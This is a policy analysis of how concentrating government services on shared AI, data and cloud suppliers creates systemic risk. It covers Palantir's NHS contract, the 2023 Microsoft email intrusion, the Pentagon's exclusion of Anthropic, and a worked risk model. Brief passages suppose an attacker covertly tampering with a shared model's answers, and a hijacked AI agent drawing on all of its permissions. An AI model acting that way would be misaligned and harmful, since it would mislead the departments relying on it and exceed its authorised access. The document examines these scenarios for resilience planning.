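Palantir's standard terms of service (2026) for the British government's online marketplace give a rough idea of what such a contract might contain, though a department can agree different terms. Under the standard terms, customers have no right to audit or inspect Palantir unless the law requires it. Once a year they can ask for an independent auditor's report, a security certificate and a letter about its latest penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system.

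#### Usage records

The standard terms let Palantir collect data on how customers use its service. When it uses these data to improve its products, it must exclude personal data and the customer's own data. After a contract ends, Palantir keeps some records, including usernames and search queries, for security purposes until two years after the last logged event.

Search queries can reveal a lot. An analyst who searches for a submarine part and a port creates a record linking the two, just as the parcel label does. The engineers therefore have a point that a supplier can hold revealing metadata without holding the files. But using those queries to build a picture of the country would break the standard terms, and there is no public evidence that Palantir has done so.

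#### Staff

Staff access is the best documented of these routes, and the evidence comes from the NHS. The Next Web's *NHS England gives Palantir contractors broader access to patient data* (2026) described a leaked briefing note about a new administrator role on the Federated Data Platform. The role lets outsiders, including Palantir's staff, see identifiable patient data without applying for each dataset, as they previously had to. They need government security clearance and a single approval from an NHS England director or someone more senior.

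Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, advises the NHS on confidentiality. Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026) reports that in June she asked for an explanation because she had not known that external staff could see identifiable data. NHS England conceded in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* that its impact assessment, the document meant to set out such risks, had listed only its own staff as having this access. It added that this part of the platform holds a small number of datasets, such as those on cancer waiting times.

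NHS England's paperwork was wrong about who could see patients' records, so a department's description of its supplier's access is weak evidence unless somebody has checked it against the system. The episode is not evidence that anyone misused patient data or carried it to another customer. To combine records across departments, the same people would need access to several customers' systems, or need to pass information to colleagues who had that access.

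#### Orders from the US government

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities require US-based companies to hand over data they host, even if the data are in another country. The House of Lords Library cites testimony that Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, gave to the French Senate in June 2025. He said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French consent. Civo, a British competitor of the American cloud companies, says the law does not require a supplier to tell its customers about a request.

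Palantir's standard terms allow it to disclose a customer's confidential information under a valid court or government order. It must notify the customer, where the law permits, and make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure. The Swiss army turned Palantir down partly because the US government might gain access to its data, according to an official report that Young and Cadwalladr cite. Campaigners also worry that such access could give Washington political leverage.

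In March 2026 Ian Murray, a British technology minister, said that his department had made no central assessment of the CLOUD Act's implications for government data. He added that the government had considered the Act and other American access laws when it approved certain transfers of personal data to the United States. But much sensitive government information, such as a submarine's delivery address, isn't personal data. An assessment designed to protect individuals would probably not cover what a foreign government could learn by combining several departments' records.

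None of this shows that American authorities have obtained British government data from Palantir. How much data an order could yield also depends on whose machines hold it. If the Ministry of Defence controls the system that runs Palantir's software, as Pollard said, Palantir may have less to hand over than a company that stores a department's files on its own servers.

#### Who owns the analysis

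A customer that owns its data can still end up in a dispute with its supplier over who owns the analysis produced from it. The New York Police Department hired Palantir in the early 2010s and cancelled the contract in 2017. According to Young and Cadwalladr, who quote BuzzFeed's reporting at the time, Palantir accepted that the department had supplied the data but claimed the resulting analysis as its intellectual property.

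Palantir's current standard terms would settle most of that dispute in the customer's favour. They define customer data, which the customer owns, to include analytical outputs that the customer creates with the service. It is less clear who would own a pattern that Palantir's staff found in usage records, because the definition covers what customers provide or create. Even if the department owned the pattern, the staff who found it would still know about it.

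### What staff give to AI tools

An AI company can receive information from a department that has never signed a contract with it. In 2023 the Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to enter sensitive official data into generative AI tools. By then staff across Whitehall were using the tools to draft policy and letters, according to *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026). The paper also cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used AI tools that their employers had not approved, and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

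The survey covered workers in general, so the figures for civil servants may be lower. But if staff in several departments favour the same chatbot, its developer may receive drafts, case notes and questions from all of them, and no department will have listed these in a risk assessment. What the developer can learn depends on how long it keeps the text and who may read it. An official contract can limit both, which is one reason to give staff an approved tool instead of just banning the others.

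### Why a shared system attracts attackers

Suppose breaking into a system costs an attacker 3, in money, time and the risk of getting caught, and each of five departments has data worth 1 to the attacker. Attacking one department loses the attacker 2, and attacking all five costs 15 for a reward of 5, so none of them is worth attacking. If the departments move to one shared system that is just as hard to break into, an attack still costs 3 but yields 5, for a profit of 2.

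Before moving to a shared AI supplier, each department could correctly assume it was too small to interest attackers. After the move this is no longer true, even though its data and staff are the same. Its lack of past attacks also becomes a poor guide to its future risk.

An attack may fail, so it is worthwhile only if the expected reward exceeds the cost. With a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, the chance of success must be above 60%. If the five datasets together also reveal a secret worth 2, the reward rises to 7 and the threshold falls to about 43%. If the attacker can reach only a single department worth 1, the attack is not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

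Attackers want different things, so sharing a system can expose a department to attackers who have no interest in it. A foreign intelligence service might value the defence ministry's data but not the parks department's. It would attack the ministry whether or not the two shared a system, but if they did, the parks department might lose its records too.

Separate systems give less protection if they all run the same product. Suppose the attacker's cost of 3 consists of 2.8 to find a flaw and 0.2 to use it against each system. Attacking one department is still not worthwhile, but attacking all five now costs 2.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.8 for a reward of 5.

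This is the monoculture argument in computer security. Its best-known statement is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists who were worried about Microsoft's dominance. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, could spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same weaknesses. Adding computers of the same kind gave no protection, so Geer and colleagues recommended using different kinds. Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist who used the word "monoculture" at a conference in 1997, probably deserves credit for borrowing it from farming.

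The Computer & Communications Industry Association published *CyberInsecurity* after warning American regulators about software monopolies during their case against Microsoft. It said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

The argument needs some adjustment for cloud services. Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about home and office computers, whose users were not security experts. They thought a society could protect its few unique and valuable systems by identifying them and assigning skilled people to them. When departments replace their own servers with a shared cloud, they swap many weakly defended machines for one system of the kind Geer and colleagues considered defensible.

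Some attackers would rather change a shared system than steal from it. If someone tampered with an AI model that several departments use, all of them could receive altered answers. The effect would resemble an accidental flaw, but the attacker would choose which answers to change and could make the changes hard to notice.

### The theft of US government email in 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, all of whom used Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558, and investigators linked them to China. The official account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents.

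The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. There were also victims in Britain, where Microsoft sent warnings to 63 prominent people.

The hackers had stolen a signing key, which lets its holder issue the digital passes that prove a user has signed in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, so the old key still worked in 2023. Because of a separate flaw, the key also gave access to organisations' mailboxes.

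The key and the flaw together let the hackers open almost any Microsoft Exchange Online mailbox in the world. None of the victims had made a mistake that let the hackers in, and no department could have stopped them by managing its passwords better. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the board finished its review.

The hackers did far less damage than their access allowed. They were looking for intelligence, so they chose people who worked on relations with China and left nearly everyone else alone. All of the clients were exposed, but the hackers used their access against only a few. Salahuddin and colleagues' claim that a breach of a supplier is a breach of every government client on its platform therefore overstates what happened here. Criminals who wanted to sell data or demand ransoms might have taken much more.

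The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. It went off in June 2023, and the staff contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft then investigated and found the other victims, most of which only it could have identified. They included the Commerce Department, which Microsoft told on 23 June.

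Engineers can restore a service after an outage, but the theft can't be undone once a foreign government has read the stolen material. This fits one of Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk, that the harm may be irreversible.

### Whether large suppliers are safer

A large supplier can spend far more on security than a small department, which may more than offset its greater appeal to attackers. In the example with five departments, suppose they pool all their security effort and the shared system becomes five times as hard to break into. An attack then costs 15 for a reward of 5, so a rational attacker wouldn't try. The supplier could cut two thirds of that effort before an attack broke even. So a shared system can be safer than five separate ones if the government doesn't cut security too far to save money.

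The calculation assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to effort. This may be too pessimistic, since one expert team can do things that five part-time administrators cannot. But it may be too optimistic if the shared system is much more complicated and gives attackers more places to look for weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that public bodies struggle to defend themselves. Salahuddin and colleagues describe how fixed budgets, slow procurement and civil service rules make it hard for these bodies to hire security staff and buy tools. They cite surveys in which 67% of organisations reported staff shortages and 66% of security monitoring teams could not keep up with their alerts. These figures are not specific to government, and they measure staffing and workload rather than successful attacks.

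The 2023 theft partly supports the case for large suppliers. The State Department's warning led Microsoft to disable the stolen key eight days later, on 24 June, which protected every customer without any of them installing anything. The hackers almost immediately began trying to trick their way back into the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that they had lost their access. If 22 organisations had run their own email servers with the same flaw, each would have had to find and fix it separately.

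The board also found that other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked and that could have blocked or detected the attack. Investigators link the same group to an earlier campaign that hit Google, and the board reported that all the other major suppliers had worked on their systems to deal with this kind of theft. A large supplier can therefore provide very good protection.

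Microsoft, one of the largest suppliers in the world, had the money and staff to protect its systems well. But the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that the company's security culture was "inadequate", and that its decisions had given security too little priority. Customers could not see that Microsoft's controls were weaker than its competitors', and those whose work depended on its products would have had trouble acting on that information.

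In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by a group that the US government has linked to Russian intelligence. The group read senior staff's email and reached some of the company's source code. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. One person's impression is only modest evidence, though he had taken part in the investigation.

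The best test would compare how often attackers break into shared and separately run systems, and how much they take each time. Neither the board's review nor the surveys make that comparison. A lower rate of break-ins would not be enough to show that shared systems are safer, because each break-in can reach more departments. The faster harm grows with the number of departments reached, the lower a shared supplier's break-in rate must be to keep total harm no higher than with separate systems.

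Departments that rely on a large supplier still need their own security staff, like those who wrote the State Department's alert. The board recommended that cloud companies give all customers the kind of log the alert relied on, at no extra charge.

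## Losing a supplier that is hard to replace

A secure and reliable supplier can still become unavailable to every department at once because someone decides to cut off access. That decision can even come from the customer's own head of government. Engineers can't fix this the way they would fix a faulty update. The departments have to wait for the decision to change or find another product, which takes longer the more their work depends on the old one.

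### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays against its wishes. Suppose a department pays £10m a year for a data platform, and a rival offers an equally good one for £8m. The rival would save the department £10m over five years. But if moving the records, rebuilding the connections and retraining the staff would cost £12m, the department is better off staying. Its supplier could raise the price to £10.4m a year before leaving became worthwhile.

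According to the House of Lords Library, a House of Commons committee identified several causes of lock-in, including long contracts that are expensive to end, technology that only the supplier controls, and unusual data formats. AI tools add another, because staff learn how one model behaves and build prompts and automated tasks around it.

Lock-in mostly costs money while the supplier stays. If the supplier goes, the department has to pay the £12m anyway, at a time it didn't choose, and may have to do without the product until the move is finished.

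### Five moves and one team

When several services lose the same supplier, they may all need the same experts to move them to a new one. If only one team can do the work, and it moves five services one at a time at 18 months each, the last service will not be ready for 90 months, or seven and a half years.

The harm depends on how long the old product keeps working. This table shows how many months each service would go without a product if the departments had six months' or two years' notice.

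| Service | Move finished after | Gap with 6 months' notice | Gap with 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 12 | 0 |
| Second | 36 months | 30 | 12 |
| Third | 54 months | 48 | 30 |
| Fourth | 72 months | 66 | 48 |
| Fifth | 90 months | 84 | 66 |
| Total | | 240 | 156 |

Each department needs 18 months to move, so with two years' notice all five could record an expected gap of zero. Each would be right if it were the only one moving, but together they would lose 156 months (13 years) of service. The total again exceeds the sum of the separate risks, this time because there are too few experts to move all five at once.

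The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A second team would cut the wait for the last service to four and a half years, and the total gap with two years' notice to 54 months. If a single team learned from experience and made each move in 20% less time than the one before, it would finish the last after about five years. If each move took one month, one team could finish all five within the six months' notice. The best recent evidence on how long a move takes in practice comes from the US military.

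### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was the first AI company to get a model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m. Until shortly before the break, it provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026).

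The dispute was about permitted uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Whoever ought to set such limits, the disagreement soon affected agencies that had no part in it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next:

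- On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms.
- On 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for the Pentagon and similar users. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.
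- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day.
- On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Some news reports date the designation to February, when Hegseth posted about it, and others to March, when the formal decision came. The deadline, counted from the later order, fell at the start of September.

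#### Agencies outside the dispute

Thirteen civilian departments and agencies took steps to stop using Claude, most of them within days. The office that manages federal personnel blocked it on 27 February. The next day, the nuclear regulator refused a request to use it, and on 2 March the Treasury announced that it was ending all use. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. The housing finance regulator also lost access because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance.

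The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That is sensible advice, but it came three days after the president's order.

The decision also affected agencies through their contractors. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trade associations told the court that their members had contracts terminated and faced rebuilding products that contained Anthropic's technology. Companies had an incentive to stress the harm in a legal brief, but the FDA example shows that an agency could lose a model even if it had no contract with the developer.

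The civilian ban lasted four weeks before the court suspended it on 26 March. No public service is known to have stopped as a result, probably because staff mostly used Claude to help with work they could still do without it. A ban on software used to pay benefits or manage hospital appointments would have been much harder to cope with.

#### Resistance inside the Pentagon

By mid-March, some military users were already putting off replacing Claude. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times and based largely on anonymous interviews, a Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated tasks. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the two sides to settle before the deadline.

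Other staff complied. One official said people were sometimes using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, a job Claude had previously done. Developers could lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and automated tasks that its developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. A Reuters source said Palantir would have to replace Anthropic's Claude model with another and rebuild parts of the software. The Pentagon could therefore lose part of the system even if it kept its contract with Palantir.

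Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the Pentagon had allowed. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. If Saunders was right, hiring more programmers would not have solved the problem, because the delay came from approval procedures.

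### How quickly a model can be replaced

Replacing the model itself can be easy. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that it takes minutes, and quoted a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified networks within hours of Trump's order.

This is consistent with Saunders's estimate, because he was describing the approval of a whole system. Lauren Kahn, a former Defense Department official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Staff also have to remove each connection to the old model separately.

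After a switch, users have to learn the new model's faults. Kahn worried that staff would at first keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement makes. Errors may therefore rise for a while after the move looks complete, and if five services change models in the same month, the rise will affect all of them at once.

The defence company Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look to other providers, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. It said it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. This forecast is plausible, though the company made it in the first week and had every reason to reassure its customers. A company that already uses several models has done the approval and training in advance, whereas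 the Pentagon's classified users had recently had only one model.

How long a public service needs to replace a model therefore depends mostly on how much has been built around it. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could probably switch in a day. Replacing the model in a targeting system, or in a benefits system that staff have built around it, could take a year or more. The 18 months assumed in the five-service example is reasonable only for systems like these.

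### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results conflict.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation under the older law, meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, was baseless. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

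ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation, made under a 2018 law. The vote was two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works, even if its motives are good. The dissenting judge thought the law required deliberate subversion.

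The majority also accepted Hegseth's reason for excluding the company from everything at once. He was "making a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining each contractor's use of Claude. That makes sense for the person deciding, since checking hundreds of uses takes time, but it also ends uses that pose no danger. The more uses a product has, the stronger the temptation not to check them.

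The courts disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over models the military was already using. A Pentagon memorandum had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, and an installed model doesn't change by itself. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. If a supplier leaves, a department with an installed copy can keep working, at least for a time, but it gets no new versions.

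The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force, but the order against civilian agencies does not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* explains that lawyers have since advised defence contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. If many drop them, the effects will go beyond what the designation requires.

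It is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Claude. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that the military was relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports they link to about this struggle, however, date from March, so they are weak evidence that it continued into the autumn.

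### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest and most capable models, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department was allowing the company to reactivate them. The suspension had lasted about two and a half weeks.

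Although export controls are meant to restrict what leaves a country, this order also took a tool from a US intelligence agency. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) had lost the model. One said some analysts learned of this on a Friday, about a week after the order. The NSA had been among the agencies testing whether such models could find weaknesses in government systems. Its "red teams", which test the agency's own networks by attacking them, also reportedly lost access to Mythos. Other government users probably lost the models too, since the suspension covered all customers, but the NSA is the only one Defense One identifies.

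The export control order explains the NSA's loss in June much better than the dispute over the supply chain designation, which some coverage linked to it. Defense One attributes the loss to the export controls, and the designation had not stopped the NSA from using Mythos earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted the model's developer. The White House was also discussing wider government use of that model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

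Trump's February order covered everything Anthropic made, so an agency that obeyed it had to find another company. The June order covered only two models, and one source told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. An older model from the same supplier would therefore be a good backup if an order covered only certain models, but useless if it covered all of the supplier's products.

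A second American supplier may not be an independent backup either. The House of Lords Library notes that OpenAI faced similar restrictions over its GPT-5.6 model. The two companies are technically separate, but the same government can restrict both. A foreign department that uses one and keeps the other in reserve may therefore have a low beta factor (β) for outages but a much higher one for legal orders from the US government.

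### The NHS extends its Palantir contract

Lock-in can also keep a supplier in place when a government would like to be less dependent on it. The NHS contract with Palantir for the Federated Data Platform began in March 2024 with a first term of three years, and can run for up to seven. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it wanted to end the contract in March 2027 (Powell, 2026, *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, House of Commons Library briefing). Two parliamentary committees had advised the government not to extend the contract.

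On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's contract for the NHS data platform would continue until 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, reported that formal procurement for its replacement will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology". Foreign companies will be able to bid, but he did not say whether Palantir could.

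The main practical argument was that a quick change would be too disruptive. A government review had concluded that it was "not practical to replace Palantir within the next four months", according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026). That seems right, because each participating hospital trust and local health board has its own version of the platform. Replacing it would involve many separate moves, and the same specialists would probably have to do a lot of them.

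Hegarty, who works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, objects that nobody had to replace Palantir in four months. The company must support the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends, so that a successor can take over. If ministers had ended the contract in March 2027, Palantir might have had to keep the platform going until March 2029, when the extended contract is now due to end.

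This is a strong objection to the four-month argument, and it changes the choice ministers faced. Either option could have kept the platform running for the same two years. If they had given notice and started an 18-month procurement in January 2027, they would have had a new supplier by July 2028, with about eight months left for the move. Under the present plan, a procurement that starts in July 2027 will finish in January 2029, two months before the contract ends. One that starts in December 2027 will finish in June 2029, three months too late.

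The government's plan has advantages too. It gives officials most of a year to design the new contract around open standards, which may make the next supplier easier to replace. A supplier that has lost a contract may also put less effort into the final two years than one that might win the next. And if the support clause still applies in 2029, the NHS could use it to cover a late move. But Hegarty (2026) points out in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have given Palantir notice but instead continued the contract for two years.

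Lock-in means staying with a supplier against one's wishes, so the extension isn't clear proof of it. NHS England maintains that the contract contains safeguards against lock-in, and ministers may have wanted to keep the platform anyway, since they reportedly believed it brought "significant benefits". Hegarty replies that NHS England has admitted it cannot show "cause and effect" behind the benefits. An independent review led by Imperial College London should help to settle this, but its final report is due in 2029, when the NHS will probably be choosing its next supplier or will already have chosen one.

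The support clause gives the NHS two years of support for an orderly exit if it decides to leave or if Palantir loses the next competition. The NHS would need that support most if a court or a foreign government forbade Palantir to provide the service, but the clause may not help then, because a contract can't oblige a company to break the law that governs it.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

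The most frequently cited evidence of this danger is the case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost his email account under American sanctions. In a statement that the House of Lords Library quotes, Microsoft denied ever cutting off the court itself and said the two had kept in touch during "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". This leaves unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court removed Khan to protect everyone else's service.

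The United States has sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court, including the prosecutor and eight judges, according to the House of Lords Library. American companies that provide services to them risk fines, and prison sentences are possible. One of the judges, Kimberly Prost of Canada, has reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts. Having several suppliers did not protect her, because the same sanctions applied to all of them.

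The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, treats these cases as proof of a much larger danger. It argues that in a dispute over trade or Greenland, Trump could "swiftly" close down Britain's government by cutting off American-owned computing. Matthias Bauer, the trade-policy researcher, doubts that Washington would go so far. The record so far supports his view, since the sanctions named individuals and the court as a whole kept its service. A general cut-off would also badly damage the American companies that sell to European governments, because few customers would trust them afterwards.

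An ally can lose access without being the target. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers worldwide. A British department that relied on either model would have lost access to it, whether or not US officials had considered Britain.

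## Modelling the risk across a whole government

The June suspension led the British government to ask what losing access to frontier models, the most capable AI models, would cost the country. According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a company blog post summarising a Financial Times report, the Cabinet Office told the business department to find out urgently. Half of the review covers what British firms lose if they go even a few weeks without a new model that competitors abroad are using. The other half covers security, including whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone fixes them. In August, officials expected to finish within weeks, but the government has not published a figure.

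The closest official number is the government's estimate of AI's benefits, which is £120bn to Britain by 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*. Google, which sells AI, commissioned the report behind the earlier figure of £400bn. If the £120bn is a yearly sum, it comes to about £2.3bn a week. A suspension like June's should cost much less, because firms could still use older models and other companies' models. They would lose only the difference between the missing model and the next best one.

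Even a good estimate of this kind would cover a single event, and mainly its effect on business. To judge the risk to public services, a government would need a model that covers several kinds of event. Building one takes six steps:

1. Map which suppliers each service depends on, at every layer.
2. Weight the services by how much harm their loss would do.
3. Choose the events that could hit several services at once.
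4. Estimate how often services would fail together.
5. Decide how harm grows with the number that fail.
6. Work out the average harm and the harm in the worst years.

No government appears to have published such a model for AI. A small invented example can show which of the missing numbers matter most.

### Mapping and weighting the services

Suppose a government has five services, each with its own main contractor. Staff trace each service down through its layers of suppliers and weight it from 1 to 5 by how much harm a week without it would do.

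| Service | Weight | Contractor | Foundation model | Cloud | Sign-in system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointments | 5 | A | X | P | S |
| Benefits | 4 | B | X | P | S |
| Police records | 4 | C | Y | P | S |
| Tax | 3 | D | X | Q | S |
| Park bookings | 1 | E | Y | Q | S |

The five services all have different contractors, but three of them need model X, three need cloud P, and all five need the same sign-in system. The services' weights add up to 17, and the three that need model X account for 12 of that, so model X supports 71% of the government's services by weight.

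Now suppose the government also knows how much of its technology budget reaches each supplier.

| Supplier | Share of spending | Share of weighted services that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | 40% | 29% |
| Cloud P | 15% | 76% |
| Model X | 2% | 71% |
| Sign-in system S | 1% | 100% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. Spending depends on price as well as need. If the sign-in company halved its price, its share of spending would fall, but every service would need it as much as before. A large purchase can also overstate the need for a supplier, as the Met Office's supercomputer does in the figures for Microsoft's AI contracts.

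Real spending figures have the same weakness. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) reports that hyperscale cloud companies and their resellers received 55% of the £17.7bn that British public bodies spent with major technology suppliers. But 95% of public bodies bought their services, so the share of spending understates how widely they are used. The 95% doesn't measure dependence either, because it counts a body that keeps a test website in the cloud the same as one that pays benefits from it. Telling the two apart requires a map of which public services would stop if the cloud service failed.

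The map also has to cover what a tool could reach, which may be more than it uses on a normal day. Nagaraj and Lee compare an AI agent's unused permissions to an undrawn overdraft. The bank's exposure looks small until the customer gets into trouble and draws all of it. Similarly, an attacker who takes over an agent will try to use every permission it has.

The weights are harder to defend than the map. A delayed cancer appointment, a missed benefit payment and a leaked police file have no common unit, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that any fixed conversion rate between such harms "hides a value judgement inside a constant". A government could avoid this by running the model once for each kind of harm, though ministers would still have to decide which result to act on. The weights also change over time, because a tax system matters more in the week before a filing deadline than in the week after.

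### Choosing the shared events

In a risk model, each event needs a cause, a layer and a list of the services it affects. If cloud P fails, the hospital, benefits and police services stop. If a court order withdraws model X, it affects the tax office but not the police. If X and P are both American, a single US government order could remove both, and only park bookings would keep working.

Published scenarios can help to fill the list, but it will still contain only what somebody has already thought of. For example, the International Telecommunication Union's *When digital systems fail*, produced with the UN's disaster agency and academics, describes failures of digital systems on land, at sea and in space.

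Banks and their supervisors use reverse stress testing to look for the rest. The analyst starts with an outcome the organisation could not survive and works back to what might cause it. In the example, the government might decide that it could not cope with losing hospital appointments and benefits for the same week. Working back through the map shows that any one of three suppliers could cause this: model X, cloud P or the sign-in system. An analyst who started from last year's outages might have found only one of them. Nagaraj and Lee think reverse stress testing matters most when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider normal for AI agents.

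### When only some failures have a shared cause

The original five-service example compared independent failures with failures that all share one cause. Most real services are probably somewhere between the two. The beta factor, β, can describe these cases if it stands for the fraction of each service's failures whose cause hits all five. As before, the services have equal weight, each fails in 2% of years, and harm grows with the square of the number that fail.

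If β is 10%, the shared cause strikes in 0.2% of years and any two services both fail in 0.2324%, as with the system and its backup earlier. Squaring adds a harm of 2 for each of the ten pairs, so:

expected harm = 0.1 + 10 × 2 × 0.002324 = 0.146

The same method gives the other rows of the table. The last column is the expected shortfall. When β is 10%, the worst 3% of years consist of 0.2% with a harm of 25, about 0.3% in which two or more services happen to fail separately, and 2.5% with a single failure.

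| Fraction of failures with a shared cause | A given pair both fail | Expected harm | Average harm in the worst 3% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.108 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.146 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.01% | 0.30 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 2% | 0.50 | 16.7 |

Each extra ten percentage points of sharing adds about 0.04 to the expected harm. A government that assumed 10% sharing when the true figure was 50% would underestimate its average harm by half and its harm in the worst years by more than two thirds, and it could not detect the mistake from the departments' own figures.

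Expected harm also depends on how fast harm grows with the number of failures. If harm grows as that number to the power 1.5 instead of its square, expected harm ranges only from 0.10 to 0.22 across the table. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, expected harm is 0.10 in every row, though the worst years still get worse.

The shared fraction depends on the type of event, and a model can combine several types. Suppose three quarters of each service's failures are ordinary outages, of which 10% have a shared cause, and the rest are withdrawals by the supplier, which always hit all five services. The overall shared fraction is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 100% = 32.5%, and the expected harm is 0.23. Most of the shared risk comes from withdrawals, even though they make up only a quarter of the failures.

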